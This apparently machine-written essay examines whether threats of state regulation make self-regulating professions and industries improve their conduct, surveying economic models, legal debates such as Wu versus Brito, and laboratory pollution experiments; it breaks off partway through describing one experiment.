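# Does the threat of state regulation discipline self-regulating professions and industries?

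## Self-regulation, regulatory threats and how to test for an effect

Under self-regulation, the members of a trade or profession, or a body they control, set and enforce its rules. Doctors, lawyers, accountants, advertisers and commodity exchanges have all worked under some version of it. The state usually stays in the background, but a minister or legislator who dislikes the results may warn that binding rules will follow unless conduct improves. Such a warning is a regulatory threat. Segerson, in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, reports that some scholars think voluntary measures against pollution are most likely to work when a strong regulatory threat accompanies them. It is hard to establish whether the same holds for professions and industries in general, because scandals, threats and reforms tend to occur together.

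### From private code to statutory regulator

Lawyers use "self-regulation" more narrowly than its literal meaning, which would include a firm setting its own quality standards. *Self-Regulation* (Ogus 1997), a survey of the law-and-economics literature, describes it as a collective constraint that does not come directly from government and produces outcomes that individual market behaviour would not. Ogus places such arrangements on two scales. The first is autonomy from government. At one end, a group writes its rules in private; in the middle, public representatives take part without having the final say; at the other end, a minister or public authority must approve the rules. The second is legal force. Standards may be purely voluntary, enforced by ostracism, binding unless a member can show that another method works as well, or backed by legal sanctions.

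A profession can rank differently on the two scales. It may write its rules with little outside interference and still have the law behind them, as when a statute lets only licensed members practise. For most purposes, though, a single scale is enough, running from a purely private code, through a body that the state oversees, to a statutory regulator. The Professional Standards Councils' *Regulatory structures*, an Australian guide, describes how professions have moved along it. Associations were once the main regulators. Governments then stepped in, at first directly and more recently through co-regulation, in which legislation gives the association a formal role, or meta-regulation, in which the state supervises indirectly and by broad principles. Most professions now operate under a mixture of these arrangements. Solicitors in England and Wales and auditors in the United States both moved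 towards the statutory end after warnings.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish frontier safety frameworks. These set out the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The first framework appeared in 2023, when no law required one. Each company writes its own, so a framework is closer to literal self-regulation than to the collective kind that Ogus describes.

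### Why states delegate and why members under-enforce

States delegate regulation mainly because practitioners know more than officials do. According to Ogus, a self-regulatory body spends less than a public agency on finding out what good practice looks like, on monitoring, because the body and its members trust each other, and on amending rules, because its procedures are less formal. The trade also bears the costs of self-regulation, whereas taxpayers typically fund a public agency. In some fields, officials know so much less than practitioners that an agency could hardly regulate alone. *The Regulation and Self-Regulation of a Complex Industry* (2017) models a case in which the firm holds most of the knowledge about what a policy would do, so the regulator depends on the industry's willingness to regulate itself. Lawyers can also argue that they need independence because they defend people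 against the state, and a government that controlled their licences could punish those who did it well.

The same arrangement gives members reasons not to police each other. Investigating a colleague costs members money, while most of the benefit goes to clients or the public. A professional body has some motive to act, because one bad practitioner damages the reputation of the rest. But each member does better still by free-riding, sharing in the good reputation while leaving restraint to others. Ogus cites a prediction that self-regulation will be viable where monitoring is cheap, local markets are few and customers move easily between suppliers. Those conditions are fairly demanding, since a client who needs a solicitor once in ten years, for example, is unlikely to move easily between suppliers.

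Ogus also reports a harsher view, that members of a self-regulating profession capture their regulator "from the outset". The evidence for this is uneven. After allowing for the cost of training and similar factors, researchers found strong signs that lawyers, dentists and suppliers of eyeglasses earned more than they would have in a competitive market, but the results for architects and some medical professions were less conclusive. Professional bodies have also banned advertising in the name of ethics, which made it harder for clients to compare prices. Strict rules can therefore serve the profession's own interests, so a count of new rules is poor evidence of better conduct.

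### The forms a threat can take

*Ruling by bullying* (Álvarez Ugarte, 2026), a study of how governments press internet companies, defines a threat of regulation as any public or private utterance or action in which officials with regulatory power express or imply a wish for conduct to change. This broad definition fits practice, since officials often leave the "or else" unspoken. But it makes testing difficult, because almost any ministerial speech would qualify, and a researcher could nearly always find a threat before an improvement. It is more useful to count only signals from officials that binding rules will follow if conduct stays as it is. *Legislative Threats* (Halfteck, 2006) adds that the legislator also promises to forgo the law if the targets comply.

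Threats of regulation differ in how much the state must still do before its rules bind anyone. A speech involves no formal step towards a rule, but it may be enough. In the 1970s the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, the American broadcasting regulator, urged broadcasters to adopt a "Family Hour" for younger viewers. They swiftly complied, though the chairman later testified to having merely offered some thoughts. A hearing takes more effort and puts executives on the record. At 2017 hearings on disinformation, Senator Dianne Feinstein told internet platforms to "do something about it, or we will". A draft bill goes further by showing the profession what the rule would look like, although many bills never pass.

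A reserve power is an enacted but unused power that a minister or regulator can activate if self-regulation fails. It removes one common reason to doubt a threat of regulation, that the legislature may not have the votes to pass it. The minister or regulator may still be unwilling to use the power, but an enacted rule with a future start date removes most of that doubt as well.

This last form also changes the incentive. A firm that faces a fixed start date can prepare for the rule but can do little to avert it. Its early adjustment is anticipatory change, which happens before a rule binds because people expect the rule. A profession that faces a conditional threat has an extra reason to change, since improvement may make legislation less likely. Changing for that reason is forestalling. Evidence that firms prepare early for a law they are sure of does not show whether a profession would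 reform to escape a law that may never come. Halfteck would combine the two forms by replacing informal threats with legislation that takes effect later and only on certain conditions. The argument for this is partly constitutional, because informal threats let individual legislators get their way without winning a majority or facing a possible veto or judicial review.

All of these depend on the threat being credible, meaning that those who hear it expect the state to carry it out if they do nothing. Ogus cites research on advertising in which self-regulatory bodies became aggressive enforcers only where they perceived a threat of public intervention, and a similar finding for commodity exchanges. This supports a disciplinary effect, but it is evidence about how hard the bodies enforced and less about whether advertisements or trading improved. Ogus also doubts that the pressure is dependable.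 Economists have argued that the possibility of a new competitor can restrain a monopolist, but the theory works only if entering and leaving the market is nearly costless. State intervention is costly, and a professional body that knows this may not believe the threat.

Outsiders see only some threats. Álvarez Ugarte coded 92 events from 2021 that a US district court described in *Missouri v. Biden*, a case about federal pressure on social media companies. Of these, 51 were emails, 14 were meetings and 2 were calls; only 23 were public announcements. Critics have attacked the district court's account of the facts and the Supreme Court found the record lacking, so the proportions are a rough guide at best. Still, a researcher who dates a threat from the first public speech may well date it too late and so mistake a response to private pressure for spontaneous improvement.

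### What "discipline" would mean

A threat disciplines a profession if conduct improves before any binding rule applies, and by more than it would have improved anyway. The improvement must also extend to what matters to clients and the public, not just what outsiders can easily see. Suppose that a professional body takes twelve months on average to settle a complaint. A minister warns it, and two years later the average is eight months. The change came before any law, so it meets the first condition. But new software might have cut the delay, and other professions might have sped up just as much without a warning. The body might also have reached eight months by dismissing the difficult complaints, in which case clients are no better off. To test for an effect, we would need a comparison that approximates the same profession without the threat, and a measure of how fairly, as well as how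 quickly, complaints are resolved.

Malani and Reif (2015), in *Interpreting Pre-trends as Anticipation*, put the role of expectations into an equation. Written out, it says that an outcome y in period t is

y(t) = λ₀·d(t) + λ₁·E[d(t+1)] + λ₂·E[d(t+2)] + … + e(t)

Here d equals 1 in a period when the rule is in force and 0 otherwise, E stands for what people expect at time t, and e covers everything else. The first coefficient, λ₀, is the effect of the rule itself. The others are the effects of expecting it one period ahead, two periods ahead and so on. Before the rule starts, d(t) is zero, so only the expectation terms can have an effect. If everyone is certain that a permanent rule will begin in three years, its effect today is λ₃ + λ₄ + λ₅ and so on. If they think it has a 50% chance, the effect is half as large, and if they think the threat is empty, there is no effect. The equation takes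 expectations as given, which is reasonable for a single doctor, who cannot change a state's law, but less so for a whole profession, whose own conduct may decide whether the law is passed.

Malani and Reif applied the idea to American states that capped punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant. Such caps reduce doctors' liability, and the supply of doctors began to rise well before states adopted them. A model that ignored anticipation estimated that the caps increased supply by 1.1 percent after adoption. Models that allowed for anticipation estimated an increase of 1.5 to 2.6 percent after adoption, plus 0.9 to 1.9 percent in each of the two years before. The simple model underestimated the effect because its "before" period already contained part of it. Similarly, a study that compares a profession just before and just after a statute can miss changes that the threat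 of the statute had already caused.

Changes made in anticipation of a law can also make things worse. Malani and Reif mention landowners who killed endangered species on their land because they expected a law that would forbid development wherever those species lived.

### Obstacles to a test

The doctors' case shows how hard it can be to interpret early change. States might have adopted caps because the supply of doctors was already changing, or for some related reason. Malani and Reif argue that anticipation is plausible, since newspapers discussed the reforms years ahead and the reforms were not aimed at doctors, but they offer no test that cleanly separates the two explanations. The problem is worse for self-regulating professions. A scandal brings ministerial warnings, but also lawsuits, hostile press coverage, lost clients and shame among members, any of which could produce reform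 without the warning. Scandals also often break when things are unusually bad, so some recovery would be likely anyway.

The usual remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares a group that gets a policy with one that does not and checks whether their paths diverge. Researchers who use it commonly assume that the policy has no effect before it begins. Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation*, observe that this assumption is ambiguous, because causes come before effects and so it would seem to hold automatically. For regulatory threats, it is sensible to treat the warning as the cause and the later statute as a separate event. But the comparison group may have heard the warning too. In an example from Malani and Reif, doctors in two states equally expect a cap, but only one state adopts it. Doctors in both states change early, so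 the two paths run parallel and the data show no sign of the anticipation that occurred. When a threat is national and covers a whole profession, there is even less to compare.

Studying only cases in which self-regulation collapsed creates a bias called selection on failure. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, uses an example from development economics to show how badly choosing cases by their outcome can mislead. Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew fast while their governments kept tight control of labour, and many scholars concluded that the control helped growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. Among East Asian countries alone, repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth. In a much larger sample that included slow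 growers, it accounted for 7 percent, and the slope was slightly negative. Geddes does not take this as disproof, since other factors might hide a real relationship, but the original inference had no basis.

The solicitors and the American auditors were both warned and later lost powers. Studying only cases like these may make warnings look ineffective, because other professions may have reformed after the same warnings and never been written about. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, makes the parallel argument about economic sanctions. A country that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has reason to concede before they begin, so most successes should end with sanctions threatened but never imposed. A study of imposed sanctions will therefore understate how often coercion works. Statutes that abolish self-regulation are the equivalent of imposed sanctions. But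 the absence of a statute does not by itself show that a threat worked, because the minister may have lost interest, lost office or been bluffing from the start.

Symbolic compliance, which means adopting visible rules, bodies or documents without changing the conduct they are meant to govern, is hard to detect. Threats may encourage it, because a minister can see a new code or complaints committee at once but may wait years for evidence about conduct. Ogus reports a related argument that self-regulatory bodies tend to improve the observable features of a service and give an appearance of uniformity. Better measurement only partly solves this problem. If a body makes it easier to complain and investigates more seriously, recorded complaints will probably rise, so a real reform can look worse in the complaint figures than a symbolic one.

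No single kind of evidence overcomes all of these obstacles. Researchers can use formal models to work out the conditions under which a threat should succeed, but not how often real threats meet them. In experiments, they can assign a threat at random and observe the groups that avoid punishment as well as those that incur it. This deals with both the common cause and the missing successes, but the stakes are small and the settings artificial. Statistical studies can cover many firms, including some the state never regulated, but researchers seldom observe what the firms expected and often have to rely on what the firms chose to report. Case histories are weakest on what would have happened otherwise, but they can provide good evidence of sequence and motive. Researchers can use letters, minutes and testimony to establish that a professional body discussed a minister's warning one day and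 changed its rules the next, or that it discussed the warning and decided to wait.

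## What economic and legal models predict

In most economic models of regulatory threats, a firm compares the cost of restraint with the cost of a rule, weighted by the chance that the state adopts it. The firm restrains itself if doing so lowers that chance enough to justify the cost. The models differ in who decides whether to regulate, what the firms know and whether they can act together. Legal scholars have asked how officials can make threats believable and whether they should make them at all.

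### The basic calculation and free-riding

In a hypothetical example, ten firms face a rule that would cost each of them 100. If none of them changes its conduct, the probability that the rule is adopted is 0.6, so each firm expects to lose 60. If all ten restrain themselves, the probability falls to 0.2 and the expected loss to 20. Each firm therefore spends 10 on restraint to reduce its expected loss from the rule by 40.

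If each firm's restraint instead lowers the probability by 0.04, a firm acting alone spends 10 to reduce its expected loss by 4. If the other nine have already acted, the tenth also spends 10 to reduce its expected loss by 4, from 24 to 20. Whatever the others do, each firm is better off by 6 if it does nothing. All ten therefore do nothing and expect to lose 60 each, although each would expect to lose only 30, including the cost of restraint, if they all acted.

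More generally, let a rule cost each of n firms C, let restraint cost each firm c, and let joint restraint lower the probability of the rule by Δ. Restraint pays for the group if ΔC > c, but it pays for a firm acting alone only if ΔC/n > c. With the figures above, a firm would restrain itself alone in an industry of three, where it gains 13.3, but not in an industry of five, where it gains 8. A professional body can change this by punishing members who refuse to restrain themselves. In the ten-firm case, any penalty above 6 is enough if the body detects offenders and is willing to punish them.

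The credibility of the threat also matters. If the firms think there is only a 50% chance that the minister is serious, and a bluffing minister never legislates, the probabilities of a rule without and with restraint fall to 0.3 and 0.1, and the joint gain falls to 20. Below a 25% chance, restraint is no longer worthwhile even for the group. But greater credibility does not prevent free-riding, since a firm acting alone gains only 4 even when everyone fully believes the threat. Making the rule more likely regardless of conduct does not help either. If the probability is 0.95 without restraint and 0.9 with it, the joint gain is only 5 and the firms would rather wait for the rule.

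Delay weakens the incentive further. With an annual discount factor of 0.9, a loss a year away counts for 90% of a loss today. If the rule would arrive in five years, the joint gain is worth 40 × 0.9⁵ today, or about 24. This still justifies a single payment of 10. But if the firms must pay 10 every year until then, the payments are worth about 41 today, which exceeds the gain, so restraint is unprofitable.

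The free-riding result depends on the assumption that each firm's contribution is small and counts equally. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, consider a regulator who will impose an emissions tax unless an industry meets a fixed target. In their two-firm example, each firm would emit 10 units without regulation, and the target is a total of 16. If both take part, each emits 8 and earns 96. If only one does, it must cut to 6 and earns 84, while the other earns 100. If neither does, the tax leaves each with 64. A firm that expects the other to do nothing will act alone, because it then earns 84 instead of 64. With more firms, some meet the target for everyone and the rest free-ride.

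So a threat can work despite free-riding, but the response costs more than necessary. The two firms together earn 184 when one does all the work, compared with 192, before tax payments, when the tax divides the work evenly. The threat can also fail if the target is tougher. With a target of 12, a firm that acts alone earns 36, the same as it would under the tax, so both firms may do nothing.

Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019), in *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, find a similar pattern when two firms must decide how much to disclose to investors. In many cases the firms can deter a disclosure rule only if one discloses more than the other, and each would prefer the other to do it. A regulator may then need only the market leaders to sign up, but the firms may also fail to agree on which of them will disclose more. Suijs and Wielhouwer mention hedge funds, which a former chairman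 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned in 2007 to regulate themselves or face government rules. The funds did not disclose enough to avert regulation.

Negotiating through a trade association may not prevent free-riding. Dawson and Segerson cite a European Environment Agency survey that found a high degree of it among small and medium-sized firms in agreements of this kind. The least willing firm can also hold back the rest. In *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Manzini 2000), a regulator negotiates with several firms at once, and the firm most hostile to environmental control essentially determines the outcome.

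### Where the probability of regulation comes from

The ten-firm example took the probabilities as given, but *Pricing by the Firm Under Regulatory Threat* (Glazer and McMillan, 1992) derived them from legislators' incentives. A monopolist sets a price, and any of N legislators may then propose a bill to regulate it. Drafting and promoting the bill costs its proposer K. Regulation is worth B to every legislator, whoever proposed it, and B rises with the firm's price. The legislators therefore have a free-rider problem of their own, since each would rather leave the work to a colleague.

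Saglam (2018), in *Self-Regulation Under Asymmetric Cost Information*, sets out the solution. Suppose that each legislator stays silent with probability x. One who waits can expect B(1 − xᴺ⁻¹), because the bill appears unless all the others stay silent, and one who proposes gets B − K. In equilibrium the two are equal, which gives xᴺ⁻¹ = K/B. The probability that at least one legislator proposes a bill is then

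L = 1 − (K/B)^(N/(N−1))

With two legislators and regulation worth four times the cost of a bill, L is about 0.94. If the firm lowers its price until regulation is worth twice the cost, L falls to 0.75. In a very large legislature, the same price cut lowers L from 0.75 to 0.5. These values are lower because each member relies more on the others.

Glazer and McMillan conclude that a threatened monopolist always charges less than an unthreatened one. Profit peaks at the monopoly price, so a very small price cut costs the firm almost nothing but noticeably reduces the risk of regulation. This argument implies some restraint but not how much. It also assumes that legislators benefit when the public does, which is less plausible where the industry funds their campaigns. The same reasoning has led economists to look for restraint in drug pricing.

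Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, place the decision with voters and consumers, who must spend time and money to organise before they can obtain a law. Firms restrain themselves just enough to make organising not worth the trouble, an idea that the three economists also tested on data about toxic releases. Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, present a simpler version. An environmental group gains one unit from each unit of pollution abatement, z, and abatement costs the industry z². A regulator who weighs the two equally would require M = 0.5. The group must spend k on a campaign to get a bill introduced, and the bill then passes with probability p. If the industry has already cut pollution by V, the campaign is worth p(M − V) to the group. It stays out if this is no more than k, so the least restraint that will forestall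 a campaign is

V = M − k/p

The industry compares the cost of that restraint, V², with the expected cost of doing nothing, pM². The figures below are from the model with k = 0.05.

| Chance that the bill passes | Restraint needed | Cost of restraint | Expected cost of doing nothing | Industry's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.028 | 0.038 | Restrain |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.125 | Do nothing |
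| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.198 | 0.225 | Restrain |

When the bill is unlikely to pass, a little restraint is enough to discourage the group from campaigning. When the bill is very likely to pass, restraint is expensive, but so is complying with the bill, and the industry saves something because the group will accept slightly less to avoid the cost of a campaign. In the middle, the group is hard to discourage, and the industry would rather risk the bill passing. Raising the probability from 0.15 to 0.5 thus eliminates voluntary restraint. The public does not necessarily lose, since a 50% chance of the full standard gives an expected abatement of 0.25, more than the 0.17 that the industry had offered.

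Firms seldom know how much a campaign would cost their opponents. Lyon and Maxwell find that greater uncertainty about this cost can increase or decrease firms' restraint. Firms may do more than is needed to deter a typical opponent, as insurance against an unusually determined one. This could help explain why some firms act voluntarily when a law seems remote. In the early 2000s, for example, 28 large companies in the Chicago Climate Exchange promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 4% although the American government opposed mandatory limits.

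### When weaker standards are a gain

In Lyon and Maxwell's model, the voluntary standard that forestalls a law is always lower than the one the law would have set. The shortfall, k/p, grows as the cost of campaigning (k) rises or the probability that a bill passes (p) falls. A profession can therefore respond to the threat of legislation and still leave the public with less than legislation would have provided.

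Whether this is a loss depends on the alternative. Without restraint, the group in the first row of the table would have to spend 0.05 for a 15% chance of winning 0.5, which is worth 0.075. It is better off with a certain 0.17. Even in the last row, 0.44 without a campaign is better than an expected 0.45 minus the cost of a campaign. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett give conditions under which restraint benefits both sides once the costs of influencing policy are included. The gain depends on those costs and on the risk that the bill fails. If the campaign has already taken place and the legislature has the votes, the public would do better with the law. The calculation also treats restraint as an irreversible investment, but a professional body can quietly stop enforcing a code.

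A regulator may also negotiate before turning to legislation. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, show that a single firm and a regulator can always find an agreement that benefits both, and that the agreement is generally stricter when legislation is more likely. For example, with Lyon and Maxwell's costs and benefits and a 0.5 probability of legislation, the firm will accept any abatement up to 0.35 and the regulator will accept anything above 0.15. At a probability of 0.8, the range acceptable to both is 0.28 to 0.45. Bargaining power determines where in the range they settle, and the whole range is below the legal standard of 0.5.

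This shortfall can be avoided. In the illustration, abatement costs the same under an agreement as under a law. If an agreement instead lets the firm choose cheaper methods, the firm will accept a stricter target. Segerson and Miceli find that abatement can then reach the socially best level if legislation is likely enough. With several firms, free-riding makes any agreement less likely.

*Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) shows how a firm can weaken the threat of a law by improving a little before it negotiates with the regulator. In the model, the regulator can put effort into making a law more likely, for instance by gathering evidence for legislators. If the firm has already improved, a law would achieve less, so the regulator puts in less effort and the firm can negotiate a softer agreement than if it had done nothing. Early improvement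 reduces welfare in this case. If the regulator can only legislate and cannot negotiate, early improvement increases welfare, because it remains even if the bill fails. If the regulator can influence the strictness of the law but not its probability, early improvement does not affect welfare.

Other models produce different results because they compare self-regulation with different alternatives. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, green and polluting lobbies compete to influence the legislature, and the resulting agreement is more efficient than the threatened pollution quota. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000) treats programmes that offer firms publicity and technical help as possibly weak tools that governments use when opponents block a tax. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, which models firms, activists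 and regulators over time, self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays.

Suijs and Wielhouwer find cases in which investors are better off under the threat of regulation than under regulation itself. For investments with a fairly good chance of success, one firm may disclose everything while the other discloses little. This is more disclosure than the firms need to deter regulation, and investors avoid the cost of a regulatory system. For riskier investments, the firms disclose just enough to cancel the benefit of regulating them.

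### A professional body with the government behind it

Professions usually act through a body that can investigate and punish members. This reduces free-riding, but the body may prefer to enforce too little. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005), in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, model a self-regulator that polices fraud and aims to maximise its members' welfare. A client hires an agent, such as a broker, to make an investment. Only the agent knows whether it succeeded, so an agent who reports failure after a success can keep the difference. Clients can rely on investigations and fines to prevent this, or pay a bonus for reporting success. When investigations are rare, fines deter little and clients must pay large bonuses. Lax enforcement thus raises members' incomes even though they compete for clients.

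The government can also investigate, but at a higher cost because it knows less. It observes how often the self-regulator investigates, then decides whether to add investigations. *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (Van Koten and Ortmann, 2014) turns the model into payoffs for an experiment. In the baseline version, shown below, an investigation costs the self-regulator 10 and the government 40. The first number in each cell is the self-regulator's payoff, and the second is the government's, which reflects the clients' gains.

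| Self-regulator's rate | Government: none | Government: low | Government: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (0%) | 10, 1 | 14, 4 | 8, 6 |
| Low (32%) | 17, 7 | 10, 9 | 0, 7 |
| High (67%) | 11, 13 | 0, 10 | 0, 9 |

Without a government, the self-regulator chooses the low rate and earns 17. Once the government can respond, it adds investigations if the self-regulator chooses the low rate, and the self-regulator earns 10. If the self-regulator does nothing, the government investigates at the high rate and the self-regulator earns 8. If the self-regulator chooses the high rate, the government stays out and the self-regulator earns 11. The self-regulator therefore doubles its investigations, and the government conducts none. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that the self-regulator will do just enough to keep the government out. The result is sensitive to costs and payoffs. In two of Van Koten and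 Ortmann's eight versions, with only three rates to choose from, both sides investigate at the low rate.

It also depends on what the government can observe. Van Koten (2018), in *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation*, considers a self-regulator that can announce a strict policy and carry out a laxer one. In the table, if the government trusts a promise of the high rate and stays out, the self-regulator can secretly use the low rate and earn 17 instead of 11. A government that anticipates this will not rely on the promise. The only stable outcome is then that the self-regulator does not investigate and the government uses the high rate, with payoffs of 8 and 6 instead of the 11 and 13 they could have had. Van Koten proposes fairly light oversight of the self-regulator to check that it does what it announced.

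Even honest enforcement by a self-regulator may benefit members at clients' expense. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007), in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, find that a self-regulator's investigations can displace the penalties that clients would otherwise impose by taking their business elsewhere.

### Hidden costs and mixed motives

A firm threatened with regulation may restrain itself more than a regulated one when officials do not know its costs. Saglam combines Glazer and McMillan's model of legislators with a standard method for regulating a monopolist whose costs are private. Because firms would exaggerate their costs if the regulator just covered whatever they reported, the regulator does best to allow a markup that rises with reported cost. A firm claiming high costs must then charge a high price and sell less. If the regulator thinks every cost between 10 and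 20 equally likely and gives no weight to the firm's profit, it sets the price at 10 less than twice the reported cost. A firm with a cost of 10 charges 10, and one with a cost of 20 charges 30.

In Saglam's simulations, every threatened firm charges less than the monopoly price, and those with costs near the top of the expected range may charge less than the regulated price, so their prices could rise after a law passes. The simulations use simple assumptions about demand, and the result requires that legislators cannot work out a firm's costs from its price. Saglam acknowledges that they might be able to, but argues that they could not prove their estimate to a court and that a firm could vary its price to mislead them.

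Hidden information also gives firms other reasons for restraint. Saglam describes a model by Heyes in which firms with high compliance costs self-regulate to reveal those costs and obtain a gentler rule. In a model by Denicolò, a firm with low compliance costs exceeds the legal requirements to persuade the regulator to set a stricter standard, which hurts its rival. Restraint before a law is therefore not enough to show that a firm was trying to prevent one.

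### Escalating sanctions and legislative threats

The economic models mostly treat regulation as one event that happens or does not. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a graded response. An agency starts with persuasion and, if a firm keeps refusing to cooperate, moves up to warnings, civil penalties, criminal penalties and finally suspension or loss of the firm's licence. When the firm improves, the agency moves back down. Ayres and Braithwaite drew this as a pyramid because most cases should end at the bottom. A second pyramid applies to whole industries, with self-regulation at the base, then self-regulation that the state enforces, and then direct regulation with increasingly automatic punishment.

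The graduated sanctions are meant to make the threat credible. An agency whose only sanction is to close a large firm will hardly ever use it, and the firm knows this. Smaller sanctions are easier to impose, and they show that the agency is willing to go further. Ayres and Braithwaite also argued that punishing first destroys goodwill among firms that would have complied anyway. Their scheme works best for an agency that deals with the same firms repeatedly and can see when they stop cooperating. A legislature considering whether to abolish a profession's powers has fewer intermediate steps and may not return to the subject for years.

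Halfteck's *Legislative Threats* uses game theory and ten case studies to examine legislative threats, which it divides into explicit, implicit, and anticipatory ones. Legislators may be able to make a threat credible by committing themselves in advance, through a reputation for carrying out earlier threats, or through emotion. Angry legislators may pass a law that calculating ones would consider too much trouble, so a profession that sees the anger has reason to give way.

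Halfteck accepts that threats can secure the usual practical advantages of self-regulation, such as better-informed rules and cheaper enforcement. But Halfteck believes the long-term damage to democratic accountability, investment and social stability always outweighs these benefits, so the best domain for legislative threats is "an empty set". This claim is much stronger than the constitutional objections alone can support. Showing that the damage always exceeds the benefits would require measuring both, and the size of the long-term effects is very uncertain.

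### The dispute between Wu and Brito

Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, defends regulatory agencies' use of threats in fast-changing industries. When the facts are unclear, a formal rule may lock a bad guess into law for years, while waiting may let an industry settle its habits and business models without any public influence. An agency can instead send a warning letter or give a speech, which is quick and easier to withdraw than a rule. Wu considers informal methods much harder to justify in mature industries, where agencies can learn enough to write a proper rule.

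One of Wu's examples is a 2004 speech in which the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission told internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including users' right to reach the applications of their choice. The agency then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that was allegedly blocking internet calls. The company agreed not to block such calls and to pay $15,000, without admitting wrongdoing.

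Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, draws the opposite lesson from the case. No binding rule contained the four freedoms, and courts later held that the agency lacked authority to regulate in that way. Brito relies on Hayek's view that the rule of law requires officials to follow rules announced beforehand, so that people can predict how the state will use its power. A threat puts pressure on its target without the public consultation that a rule requires, and the target may have no final decision to challenge in court.

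Brito also calls Wu's choice between a premature rule and inaction a false dilemma, because an agency can investigate, hold workshops or ask for public comment. This objection is fair where delay would do little harm, but less convincing where firms are making decisions that will be hard to reverse, since an inquiry does not restrain them in the meantime. Brito's stronger point is that an agency that knows too little to write a sound rule may also know too little to make a sound threat, and firms will change their conduct in either case.

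Wu replies that an agency can retract a mistaken threat. Brito sees no evidence that this usually happens and expects agencies to protect their reputations. The economic models also suggest that firms will be less likely to believe the next threat from an agency that readily withdraws them, so the flexibility that makes threats attractive to Wu may also make them less effective.

Brito's main case is Buckyballs, small magnetic balls sold as a desk toy. After reports that children had swallowed such magnets and suffered intestinal blockages, the Consumer Product Safety Commission contacted the manufacturer. The company changed its labels, added warnings and cooperated in a recall, but Brito says the agency's threats eventually drove it out of business. The case shows how much informal pressure can harm a company. It is weaker evidence against threats made in place of law, because a binding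 toy-safety standard already applied when the agency first made contact. The dispute is mostly about whether officials should use threats, and both sides assume threats change conduct.

### Testable predictions

If Glazer and McMillan are right, restraint should appear before any bill is introduced and weaken when the threat recedes. Prices and enforcement rates can quickly return to their earlier levels. Changes that required a large investment should last longer, so a reform that survives the threat may reflect sunk costs rather than a lasting change of attitude.

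Lyon and Maxwell predict that firms will not always show more restraint as a law becomes more likely, because there is a middle range of likelihood in which they stop trying to avert it. A study that fits a straight line to the relationship could therefore find no effect even if threats have large effects at low and high likelihoods. Studies would do better to measure how much firms think their conduct will change the chance of a law.

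Concentrated industries should respond more to the threat of regulation than fragmented ones, unless the fragmented ones have a body that can punish members who refuse to cooperate. When the threat is tied to a target for the whole industry, a few large firms should make most of the effort to meet it. Officials who have carried out earlier threats should get more compliance than those who have not.

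DeMarzo and colleagues predict that a self-regulator will raise its enforcement to about the level the government would choose, and no further. Van Koten's version predicts this only where outsiders can verify enforcement. Where they cannot, announced standards should rise while investigations stay low. A researcher would need records of investigations and penalties, as well as the published rules, to distinguish these outcomes.

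## What controlled experiments show

Researchers have used laboratory games to test whether a regulatory threat changes conduct. Players choose how much to pollute, knowing that a tax will follow if the group misses a target. In survey experiments, researchers have described voluntary programmes to voters, activists and officials and asked them whether they still want the government to regulate. The answers suggest how much firms must do to weaken the threat of regulation.

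### The pollution game

Pollution from many farms can drain into the same river. A regulator can measure the total in the water, but finding out how much each farm contributed would be prohibitively expensive. Segerson and Wu (2006) therefore proposed setting one target for all the farms in an area and, if they missed it, taxing every farm based on the total. *Voluntary-threat Approaches To Reduce Ambient Water Pollution* (Suter, Segerson and colleagues 2010) tested the proposal in a laboratory and concluded that the severity of the threatened tax and the opportunity to communicate were critical. The rules and numbers below are from a conference version of the study, *An Experimental Exploration of Voluntary Mechanisms to Reduce Nonpoint Source Water Pollution* (Suter, Vossler and colleagues 2006).

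The participants played in groups of six at Cornell University and earned about $20 each. Each player ran an imaginary firm that earned the most when it emitted 20 units. Cutting emissions by *a* units cost 13*a*³ tokens, at 70,000 tokens to the dollar, so each additional unit cost more to cut. There was no policy for the first five rounds, and players emitted about 20 units each. The group then had a total target of 72 units, 40% below its earlier 120, for at least 18 more rounds. The cheapest way to reach the target was for each player to emit 12 units, which cost each of them 6,656 tokens a round, or about ten cents.

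If the group emitted more than the target of 72 units, a tax applied for the next three rounds. In each round, every player paid 2,500 tokens for each unit by which the group's total exceeded a threshold. The threshold was lower than the target, so players had to pay even if the group now emitted exactly 72 units. In the milder version the threshold was 66, and each player in such a group would pay 2,500 × 6 × 3 = 45,000 tokens over the three rounds. In the harsher version the threshold was 50, and each would pay 165,000. After three rounds the tax ended and the group had another chance.

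In the previous section's ten-firm example, each firm did better by free-riding whatever the others did. Here, a player gains from restraint as long as the other five also restrain themselves. Otherwise the effort is wasted. If the other five emit 20 units each, the total is already 100, and the sixth cannot bring it down to 72 even by emitting nothing. Both outcomes are therefore equally stable, because no player gains by changing course alone, whether everybody acts or nobody does.

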